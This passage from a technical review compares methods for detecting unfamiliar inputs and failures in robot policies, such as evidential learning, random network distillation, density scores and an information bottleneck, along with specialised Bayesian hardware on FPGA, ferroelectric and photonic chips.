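The memory and time needed grow with the number of stored examples. About 1,500 starting scenes give a matrix of 2.25 million numbers, or 9 megabytes. Scoring a whole run also requires examples from later in the demonstrations. Keller and colleagues stored about 10,000 examples for this, which gives a 400-megabyte matrix. The AGX Orin would take about two milliseconds to read it for each score.

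### What the features leave out

A distance score works only if the features keep unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones, so it can fail when feature collapse occurs. Some training methods help preserve distances, but they require retraining the policy, which Keller and colleagues wanted to avoid.

A score can miss a change that is plainly present in the input. In one test, they shifted the robot's reported hand position by 3 centimetres. The backbone head had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing, and the decoder head and the two policies reached only 0.62. A separate head that read only the robot's reported state reached 1.00. The backbone head probably misses the change because it combines eight state values with 2,880 values from the images and the instruction.

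An engineer can also use separate heads for each camera, the instruction and the robot's state to see which input is unusual, but these heads miss unfamiliar combinations of inputs. When the instruction came from another task and named objects that were not in the scene, every separate head that read its input before the policy combined the inputs scored 0.50. The backbone head scored 0.93, the decoder head 1.00 and the two policies 0.97.

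High scores did not always mean that the policy performed worse. Slight image noise raised the wrist-camera head's score without reducing success. Among the changes that the decoder head detected almost perfectly, some lowered the policy's success rate by less than 20 percentage points and others made it fail every time. Keller and colleagues did not test whether the heads would give timely alarms with an acceptable number of false ones.

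### Evidential learning

An ordinary regression network can predict a mean and a noise variance. An evidential network also predicts how uncertain those two numbers are. For a single output, it produces a mean μ and three positive numbers κ, ψ and ν, from which one calculates

$$\text{aleatoric}=\frac{\psi}{\nu-2},\qquad \text{epistemic}=\frac{\psi}{\kappa\,(\nu-2)}$$

κ acts like the number of observations used to estimate the mean, so a larger κ gives a smaller epistemic term. The network needs only one training run and a few extra outputs, which makes this one of the methods that need the least compute.

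The main objection is that training may not determine the epistemic term. The loss compares the true value with a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. For a given μ and ν, the width of that distribution depends on ψ and κ only through the product ψ(1 + κ)/κ. Different pairs with the same product therefore have exactly the same loss:

| κ | ψ | ν | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
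|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The total variance is 1 in both rows, and no amount of data could favour one row over the other under this loss. The total can be wrong too, because the network learns it from the size of its errors on the training data. Dong, Chung and colleagues (*ELLIPSE*, 2026) cite earlier work arguing that evidential uncertainty behaves more like an estimate of the error than a faithful measure of uncertainty. They use the method anyway and try to correct its overconfidence.

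The system guides a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot robot along staircases. From a laser scan, the network predicts five waypoints spaced half a metre apart and draws an uncertainty ellipse around each. The network runs more than ten times per second on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. The team trained it on 21 staircases and tested it on four others.

They made two corrections. During training, they added artificial scans, shifted up to 20 centimetres to the side of the demonstrated path and rotated by up to 30 degrees, with waypoints leading back to the path. After training, they rescaled the ellipses using two of the test staircases. For example, if the network's 98% ellipses contained 90% of the true waypoints on those staircases, the robot would use the 98% ellipses for 90% coverage.

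The table shows how often the rescaled 90% ellipses contained the true waypoint on the other two staircases. The ranges cover the five waypoints.

| Artificial scans used for | Coverage | Area of the ellipses |
|---|---|---|
| Training and rescaling | 84–92% | 0.10–0.88 m² |
| Rescaling only | 73–91% | 0.22–1.52 m² |
| Neither | 49–73% | 0.06–0.69 m² |

Without the artificial scans, the ellipses were far too small even after rescaling. Most of the improvement therefore came from more varied data, which might have helped an ensemble too. The ellipses represent total uncertainty, so these results do not show whether the epistemic term is meaningful.

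The artificial scans also improved the waypoints. Over 34 floors, a person had to intervene once with the scans and eight times without them, in runs where the planner ignored the ellipses. Dong and colleagues also built a planner that follows uncertain waypoints less strictly and stores recent confident ones, but they show its benefit only through examples. Without the artificial scans, the robot still ran into obstacles with this planner, because the network predicted wrong waypoints with high confidence.

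### Random network distillation

Random network distillation uses two small networks. The target has random weights that never change. The predictor learns to reproduce the target's output on familiar data, and its remaining error on a new input is the score:

$$s(x)=\big\|f_{\text{predictor}}(x)-g_{\text{target}}(x)\big\|$$

The straight-line example from the section on ensembles shows why this works. The target is *g*(*x*) = 3*x* − 1, and the predictor starts at zero and trains only at *x* = 1, where the target is 2. Gradient descent raises the intercept and the slope equally, so the predictor becomes 1 + *x*. The error is 0 at *x* = 1, 4 at *x* = 3 and 8 at *x* = 5, so it grows with distance from the training point, as the spread of an ensemble does.

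It has the same weakness. With a second training point, the predictor would match the target everywhere, so the score would be zero even at *x* = 100. The designer therefore has to choose a predictor and a target that extrapolate differently.

FIPER, the failure monitor from Römer, Kobras and colleagues, applies this method to the features from a policy's image encoder. Using features worked much better than using raw images, partly because the encoder discards details that do not matter to the policy. It also made 10 to 50 successful runs enough to train the predictor.

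Together, the two networks have more than 31 million weights, which take up at least 126 megabytes as 32-bit numbers. That is nearly as much memory as one of the larger depth networks from the earlier timings uses. But the layers are fully connected, so a forward pass has to read each weight only once, and the AGX Orin could do that in less than a millisecond.

FIPER as a whole is not a single-pass method, because its other score, the entropy of the planned actions, requires sampling 30 to 256 action sequences at every decision.

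### Density scores

A density score flags observations that are improbable under the training distribution. Xu and colleagues compared two such scores in FAIL-Detect, their system for detecting failures without failure data. Its observations combine image features with the robot's joint positions and similar readings. Both scores use a flow, a network that gradually turns these observations into Gaussian noise.

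The score called lopO calculates the density of the observation itself. This requires adding up how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space along the way, which is hard to estimate for observations with 274 to 6,732 numbers. The score called logpZO skips that calculation. During training, the network sees mixtures of an observation *O* and random noise *Z*, and learns to predict *Z* − *O*. At run time, it takes a single step from the observation towards the noise and measures the squared length of the result:

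$$\hat Z=O+f(O,0),\qquad \text{score}=\|\hat Z\|^2$$

With a single step, the result for a familiar observation should be close to zero, rather than close to a sample of Gaussian noise as Xu and colleagues describe it. The network's only input is the observation, which contains no information about the noise, so its best prediction of *Z* − *O* is −*O*. The score then measures how far the network's prediction is from −*O* on a new observation, which makes it more like the prediction error in random network distillation than a true density.

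The two scores also performed similarly. Across 16 comparisons in simulation, logpZO ranked in the top three of nine scores 11 times and random network distillation 10 times. On real robots, they ranked in the top three in 9 and 8 of 12 comparisons, respectively. Two evidential scores did less well in simulation. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robots using the best score in each setting, so a team that has to choose one score in advance should expect lower accuracy.

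Römer, Kobras and colleagues tested several of the same ideas on their three simulated and two real tasks. For each method, they used the threshold type and averaging-window length that worked best.

| Score | Failed runs caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest cluster of features | 99% | 76% | 61% | 0.09 |
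| Random network distillation | 89% | 55% | 67% | 0.18 |
| logpZO | 55% | 16% | 69% | 0.35 |
| Entropy of planned actions | 92% | 44% | 74% | 0.25 |
| FIPER (distillation and entropy together) | 92% | 35% | 78% | 0.30 |

None of the three scores based only on observations did better than the entropy of the planned actions. Adding random network distillation to the entropy improved balanced accuracy by four points, mostly by preventing false alarms.

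Such scores cannot detect a change before it is visible in the images. In one of the real tasks, a robot had to fold a rope into a pretzel, and the team sometimes turned the rope around its own axis, which changed how it bent. The first images looked normal, and the difference became visible only after the robot had put one end down and the rope sprang back.

Xu and colleagues also noticed that their learned scores sometimes depended mainly on simple readings, such as whether the gripper was open, and little on the images.

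### A bottleneck inside the policy

Wang and colleagues build the detector into the navigation policy itself. In their method, InFeR, the image encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each feature, and the policy chooses its action from a random sample of those features. Training minimises

$$\text{loss}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid o)}\big[\ln p(a\mid z)\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid o)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

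where *o* is the image, *a* is the human driver's action and *q* is the distribution over features. The first term rewards copying the driver. The second pulls every feature towards the same standard Gaussian, whatever the image shows. A feature can move away from that Gaussian only if doing so improves the actions enough to be worth the penalty, so the features should keep little except what the policy needs for driving.

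At run time, the score is the second term of the loss without β. Each feature contributes ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) to it. With σ = 0.9, that is 0.14 for a feature with a mean of 0.5 and 4.5 for one with a mean of 3. Training keeps the score low on training images but does nothing to make it high on others, so an unfamiliar obstacle could in principle get a low score.

The method adds only two small linear layers, but engineers have to retrain the policy from scratch, which slightly reduced its ordinary performance. The original policy succeeded 90% of the time on each of two navigation tasks, while the retrained policy succeeded 90% of the time on one and 80% on the other.

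When the score crosses its conformal threshold, the robot also needs to know where the problem is. A technique called Grad-CAM runs one backward pass through the encoder to find which of its internal feature maps *A*ₖ would change the score most, and adds them up into a heat map:

$$M=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k\alpha_kA_k\Big),\qquad \alpha_k=\text{average gradient of the score with respect to }A_k$$

The robot divides the heat map into left, centre and right. If the left or right side is responsible for the input being unfamiliar, the robot turns the other way. Otherwise it backs up by replaying its recent movements in reverse.

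To test detection, Wang and colleagues recorded 180 ten-second trajectories, half of them normal. In the other half, a failure began after eight seconds when the camera went black, something blocked the path, or an obstacle suddenly appeared close by. Half of all the recordings came from kinds of office and garden missing from the training data. InFeR detected the failures better than random network distillation, a density score and several autoencoders. Its heat maps were also more useful. In one scene, InFeR highlighted a closed door, while an autoencoder using the same kind of score highlighted the texture of the floor.

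They then tested the method on a Spot robot with an onboard AGX Orin, running 20 trials for each type of failure. A trial counts as handled if the robot recovered, or called for help when it could not have recovered alone. The last column shows results for a version that chose recovery movements at random instead of using the heat map.

| Failure | Detected | Handled | Average time | Handled without the heat map |
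|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black camera image | 100% | 100% | 5.0 s | 100% |
| Dead end | 100% | 95% | 11.3 s | 75% |
| Blocked path with a way out nearby | 100% | 75% | 7.3 s | 55% |
| Sudden close obstacle | 90% | 85% | 2.2 s | 55% |

The heat map clearly helped, especially with sudden obstacles. But when a path was blocked, false highlights in the heat map sometimes steered the robot back to the spot it had just left. A second policy, which navigates towards a target image, handled 70% of sudden obstacles and 95% of unreachable targets.

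Detecting 20 failures out of 20 is still compatible with a true detection rate of about 86%. Every trial contained a failure, so these rates do not measure how often the robot would stop needlessly.

In a longer demonstration, the robot travelled 300 metres from a cluttered indoor plaza through a park without human help. On the way, it freed itself from clutter and from a corner, and turned away from a kind of railing missing from its training data. The demonstration covered a single route, but few other detectors in this field have guided a real robot's recovery.

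### Direct comparisons with ensembles

The InFeR, FIPER, FAIL-Detect and ELLIPSE experiments did not include an ensemble, so they cannot show what a robot loses by using only one model. FAIL-Detect and FIPER both cite an earlier study in which random network distillation outperformed ensembles, but neither repeats that comparison in its own robot experiments.

The kernel-variance heads have the best direct evidence. Overall they did about as well as an ensemble of two policies, but the backbone head was measurably worse at detecting shifts in the robot's joints or reported hand position. Two policies is the smallest possible ensemble, and in the earlier tests on a real arm, four detected failures more accurately than two. Nobody has compared the heads with a four-policy ensemble, or with any ensemble on a real robot.

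Single-pass methods had mixed results against ensembles in the comparisons from earlier sections. The last-layer Laplace approximation came close to an ensemble of five at detecting unfamiliar images. On a real arm, logpZO caught more failures than two policies did, but its average balanced accuracy was lower. Ensembles gave clearly better uncertainty estimates than evidential learning in Sudhakar and colleagues' depth tests, and averted far more crashes than McAllister and colleagues' alarm for unlikely images. Averaging an ensemble's predictions also improves them, which a detector cannot do even if its warnings are as good.

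The scores that came closest to ensembles use features from a network trained for the task, while the alarm for unlikely images responded to any visual novelty. Even the kernel-variance heads are not interchangeable with an ensemble. Within a single task, the backbone head and the two policies ranked starting scenes differently, with a correlation of only about 0.25. Outcomes varied too much between runs for Keller and colleagues to tell which ranking was better.

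## Special-purpose processors for Bayesian networks

The methods in the previous section save computation by not comparing several predictions. Some chip designers instead keep the repeated predictions and build processors that compute them faster and with less energy. They report large savings, but their networks were small and most of the results came from simulations or design software. None of their experiments involved a moving robot.

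### Why random weights are awkward for ordinary chips

A Gaussian variational network needs a new value *w* = μ + σε for every weight in every forward pass. An ordinary processor reads μ and σ from memory, generates the random number ε and calculates *w*. It often then writes *w* to memory and reads it back before multiplying, which makes four memory accesses per weight, compared with one in a network with fixed weights.

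ResNet-18, a common image network, has 11.7 million weights, according to *Constrained Co-Design for Photonic Bayesian Neural Networks* (Borras, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Drawing a random number for each weight in each of thirty passes takes 351 million numbers per image, or 10.5 billion per second for a camera that takes 30 images per second. *Probabilistic Photonic Computing with Chaotic Light* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Borras and colleagues, 2024) reports that a server with AMD processors generated only millions per second. GPUs are much faster, but they use energy for every number and every memory access.

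*A 185 TOPS/W/mm2 Bayesian Inference Engine with 640 aJ, Write-Free FeFET GRNG* (Enciso, Niu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that on a chip that generates every weight and writes it back, each sampling pass uses about 6.2 times as much energy per 8-bit operation as a pass with fixed weights. Twenty sampling passes would therefore use about 124 times the energy of one fixed-weight pass.

This problem mainly affects networks with Gaussian weights. An ensemble needs no random numbers while it runs, MC dropout needs only one random bit per unit, and the probabilistic forward pass uses formulas instead of random draws. A chip that only generated random numbers more efficiently would not help a robot that runs an ensemble of ten depth networks.

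### Dropout on a programmable chip

*Algorithm and Hardware Co-Design for Efficient Complex-Valued Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses dropout to avoid generating Gaussian random numbers. Its processor is an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture to suit a particular network. The weights stay fixed, and a digital circuit switches off whole channels at random in each pass. An ordinary layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 × 3 filters has 36,864 weights, but this kind of dropout needs only 64 random bits.

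The networks classify patches of satellite radar images of Chicago and Houston. Radar data consist of complex numbers, and multiplying two of them takes four real-number multiplications. The faster of two chip layouts runs all four at once on separate circuits. Zhang and colleagues do not state the size of the patches or the number of weights.

| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | 5 | 10 |
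| Three samples on the FPGA | 0.70 ms | 3.64 ms |
| Three samples on the GPU | 9.65 ms | 16.73 ms |
| Power, FPGA against GPU | 3.8 W against 112 W | 4.7 W against 112 W |
| Energy per pass, FPGA against GPU | 0.89 mJ against 360 mJ | 5.64 mJ against 625 mJ |

The FPGA uses less than 1% of the GPU's energy per pass, but the GPU is an RTX 3090 Ti, a desktop card that no small robot would carry. The Jetson's GPU, which drew 7.4 watts in the depth tests, would be a fairer comparison. The FPGA is also about 14 times as fast as the GPU on the small network, but only 4.6 times as fast on the large one. A tiny network probably leaves most of a desktop GPU idle, so the gap could shrink further for networks of the size robots use. The FPGA times come from the design software's reports, not from timing a running board.

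Each dropout circuit takes up space on the chip. Adding one to a small digit-recognition network increased the use of two kinds of logic resource by about 10%. Zhang and colleagues therefore searched for the best places to apply dropout. For the large radar network, their chosen placement cut the calibration error from 6.2% to 1.3% and the number of dropout circuits from twelve to eight.

They did not test whether the networks recognise unfamiliar inputs. Three samples would also give a rough disagreement score, since the formula for small ensembles puts the relative error of their spread at about 50%.

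### Random weights from ferroelectric transistors

Enciso and colleagues designed their processor for drones that search for missing people. A drone has to descend to check each possible sighting, so false detections waste its battery.

The design uses ferroelectric transistors. Each contains a layer that stays electrically polarised after the power is off, and the polarisation changes how easily the transistor conducts. Very small ones switch abruptly and unpredictably, which makes them poor at storing precise values but useful as a source of randomness. Each Bayesian weight has 16 of them, and the chip works as follows:

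1. Before first use, a weak 2.8-volt pulse leaves each of the 16 transistors in a random state.
2. For each draw, a digital circuit turns on eight of them and collects their combined current on a capacitor. The sum of several independent random values is roughly Gaussian, so the capacitor's voltage can serve as ε.
3. That voltage controls other transistors that store σ, which gives σε.
4. The input scales the result, and the currents from a column of 64 weights add up on a shared wire.
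5. A second array multiplies the input by the means μ. It does this only once per input, and digital logic adds the two results.

The multiplication therefore happens where the weights are stored, and sampled weights never move to or from memory. The device noise is fixed after step 1, and the variation between draws comes from the selection circuit. Reprogramming the transistors for every draw would wear them out, halving the range of the random numbers within 30,000 cycles.

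There are 12,870 ways to choose eight transistors from 16. The circuit that Enciso and colleagues describe can select at most 1,296 of these combinations, because it rearranges its selection signals only within groups of four. That should still be plenty for the 20 draws they use.

Generating each random number takes 640 attojoules (0.00064 picojoules), 560 times less than in the best earlier design. This step accounts for only 0.4% of the energy of a full multiplication, so making it more efficient would save almost nothing. Converting the analogue currents into digital values takes 99%.

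Enciso and colleagues made individual transistors and measured them, including the distribution of their random numbers. They estimated the whole processor's energy use and speed from circuit simulations. They trained YOLO26n, a small object detector, to find people in photographs taken from heights of 15 to 75 metres. Only its last layer has random weights. They estimate that processing each image takes 13.8 milliseconds and 3.7 millijoules, excluding some operations that need a separate processor.

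The table compares an ordinary YOLO26n with the Bayesian version, using the measured distribution of random numbers. Detection accuracy is mean average precision, where 1 is perfect. The risk score averages the share of people missed as the drone discards more and more of its least confident detections, so lower is better.

| Conditions | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Bayesian | Risk, ordinary | Risk, Bayesian |
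|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 0.857 | 0.861 | 0.305 | 0.224 |
| Artificial fog | 0.697 | 0.753 | 0.474 | 0.412 |
| Artificial frost | 0.585 | 0.628 | 0.547 | 0.465 |
| Artificial motion blur | 0.796 | 0.829 | 0.419 | 0.376 |
| Artificial snow | 0.692 | 0.726 | 0.472 | 0.383 |

The Bayesian detector had a lower risk in every condition. An ideal Gaussian generator gave almost the same results as the imperfect one, which is good evidence that the network tolerates the device's noise. The case for choosing this method over others is weaker, because the comparison did not include MC dropout, an ensemble or a last-layer Laplace approximation. The scores also depend on overall confidence and do not isolate epistemic uncertainty.

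The test did not cover ageing or the gradual disturbance that reading can cause. Temperature could matter too, because it shifts the average of the random numbers. The chip corrects that average once, by adjusting the stored means, so the correction might no longer be accurate after a drone climbs into colder air.

### Samples from noisy light

Klein's thesis covers a processor, developed with Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues, that computes with light. Its randomness comes from chaotic light, a mixture of many frequencies whose interference makes the brightness fluctuate. The fluctuations grow as the light gets brighter, so the processor needs a way to set the spread of the brightness separately from its mean.

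It does this by representing each value as the sum of nine pulses. The standard deviation is 0.47 when one pulse carries a total brightness of 1, and 0.29 when that brightness is split equally among all nine, because their independent fluctuations partly cancel. Without other noise, it would fall to a third of 0.47, or about 0.16, but electronic noise in the detector limits the reduction.

The pulses then pass through a four-by-four grid of cells. Each cell absorbs a fixed share of the light, which multiplies the signal by a weight, and merging two beams adds their values. Reprogramming a cell takes a 200-nanosecond pulse, which is far too slow to set a new weight for every draw, so the weights stay fixed and the randomness is in the signals. Four colours of light carry four independent samples at once, giving 70.4 billion pulses, or about 7.8 billion complete values, per second.

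The researchers measured these operations on a real chip, including averaging blocks of four pixels in an image. They also trained a network on the handwritten digits 0 to 8 and tested whether it recognised 9 as unfamiliar. The *Supplementary Information for Probabilistic Photonic Computing with Chaotic Light* describes this test as a software calculation, with a standard averaging function in place of the optical grid and random numbers drawn from a formula fitted to the measured noise. The network classified 99.37% of the familiar digits correctly, and its average mutual information was about 25 times higher for the nines than for the familiar digits.

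In *Uncertainty Reasoning with Photonic Bayesian Machines*, Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Borras and colleagues (2025) describe a processor that computes one random convolution in 37.5 picoseconds. They used it to classify microscope images of blood cells and detect unfamiliar ones. Its digital connection carries 1.28 terabits per second. Using its full capacity would take 160 gigabytes per second, over three-quarters of the AGX Orin's memory bandwidth.

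Zhuge, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Photonic Bayesian Neural Networks*, use noise in optical components to make the network's weights random. The network reached up to 98% accuracy on handwritten digits when modeled from measurements of its components.

Borras and colleagues simulated a larger network, ResNet-18, with the restrictions of the 2025 processor, which can represent average signals only between −1 and 1. With noise in the signals, as in that processor, the network needed a range in the thousands, and training failed until they widened the simulated range. With noise in the weights, which stay small, training under the original restrictions recovered much of the lost performance. They did not measure speed or energy.

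The 2024 experiment also needed an optical amplifier, a waveform generator, an oscilloscope and a PC. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists a project to build chaotic light sources into optical chips, so a compact version is still a research goal.

### From test networks to robots

The ferroelectric design stores every weight on the chip to avoid rewriting. For YOLO26n it needs 76 square millimetres, which holds about 6.9 million weights. At the same density, the larger depth network from the Orin tests, with roughly 34 million weights, would need about 380 square millimetres. X-VLA, one of the manipulation policies described earlier, has 900 million weights and would need about 10,000 square millimetres, spread over many chips. Both estimates assume that nearly all the weights are fixed, and random weights take up more space.

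Making only one layer random keeps the hardware small but removes much of the reason for a special chip. YOLO26n's last layer occupies 24 of the design's 1,683 arrays, or 1.4%. If its share of the computation were similar, a conventional chip could sample that layer 20 times using about as much energy in total as 2.8 ordinary passes, even if each sampled operation took 6.2 times the energy of an ordinary one. Sampling every weight 20 times would take as much energy as 124 ordinary passes.

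If the random layer comes earlier in the network, the processor has to repeat every layer after it for each sample. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues suggest running one random layer on the optical chip and the rest on digital hardware. For a camera network, the repeated digital layers could take up most of the inference time, however fast the optical chip is.

Computing inside the memory may still save a lot of energy. The simulated chip uses 3.7 millijoules per image, compared with about 84 measured for the compiled fruit detector on a Jetson, although the networks and measurements differ. But an ordinary network or an ensemble could benefit too, so the saving is not a reason to choose Bayesian weights specifically.

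Of the three designs, only the FPGA design uses a chip that a robotics team can buy today. It could suit a small classifier for radar data, if the team is willing to design circuits for its network and add a second board to the robot. Depth estimation, mapping and route planning would still run on the robot's main computer, as would any ensemble used to check them.
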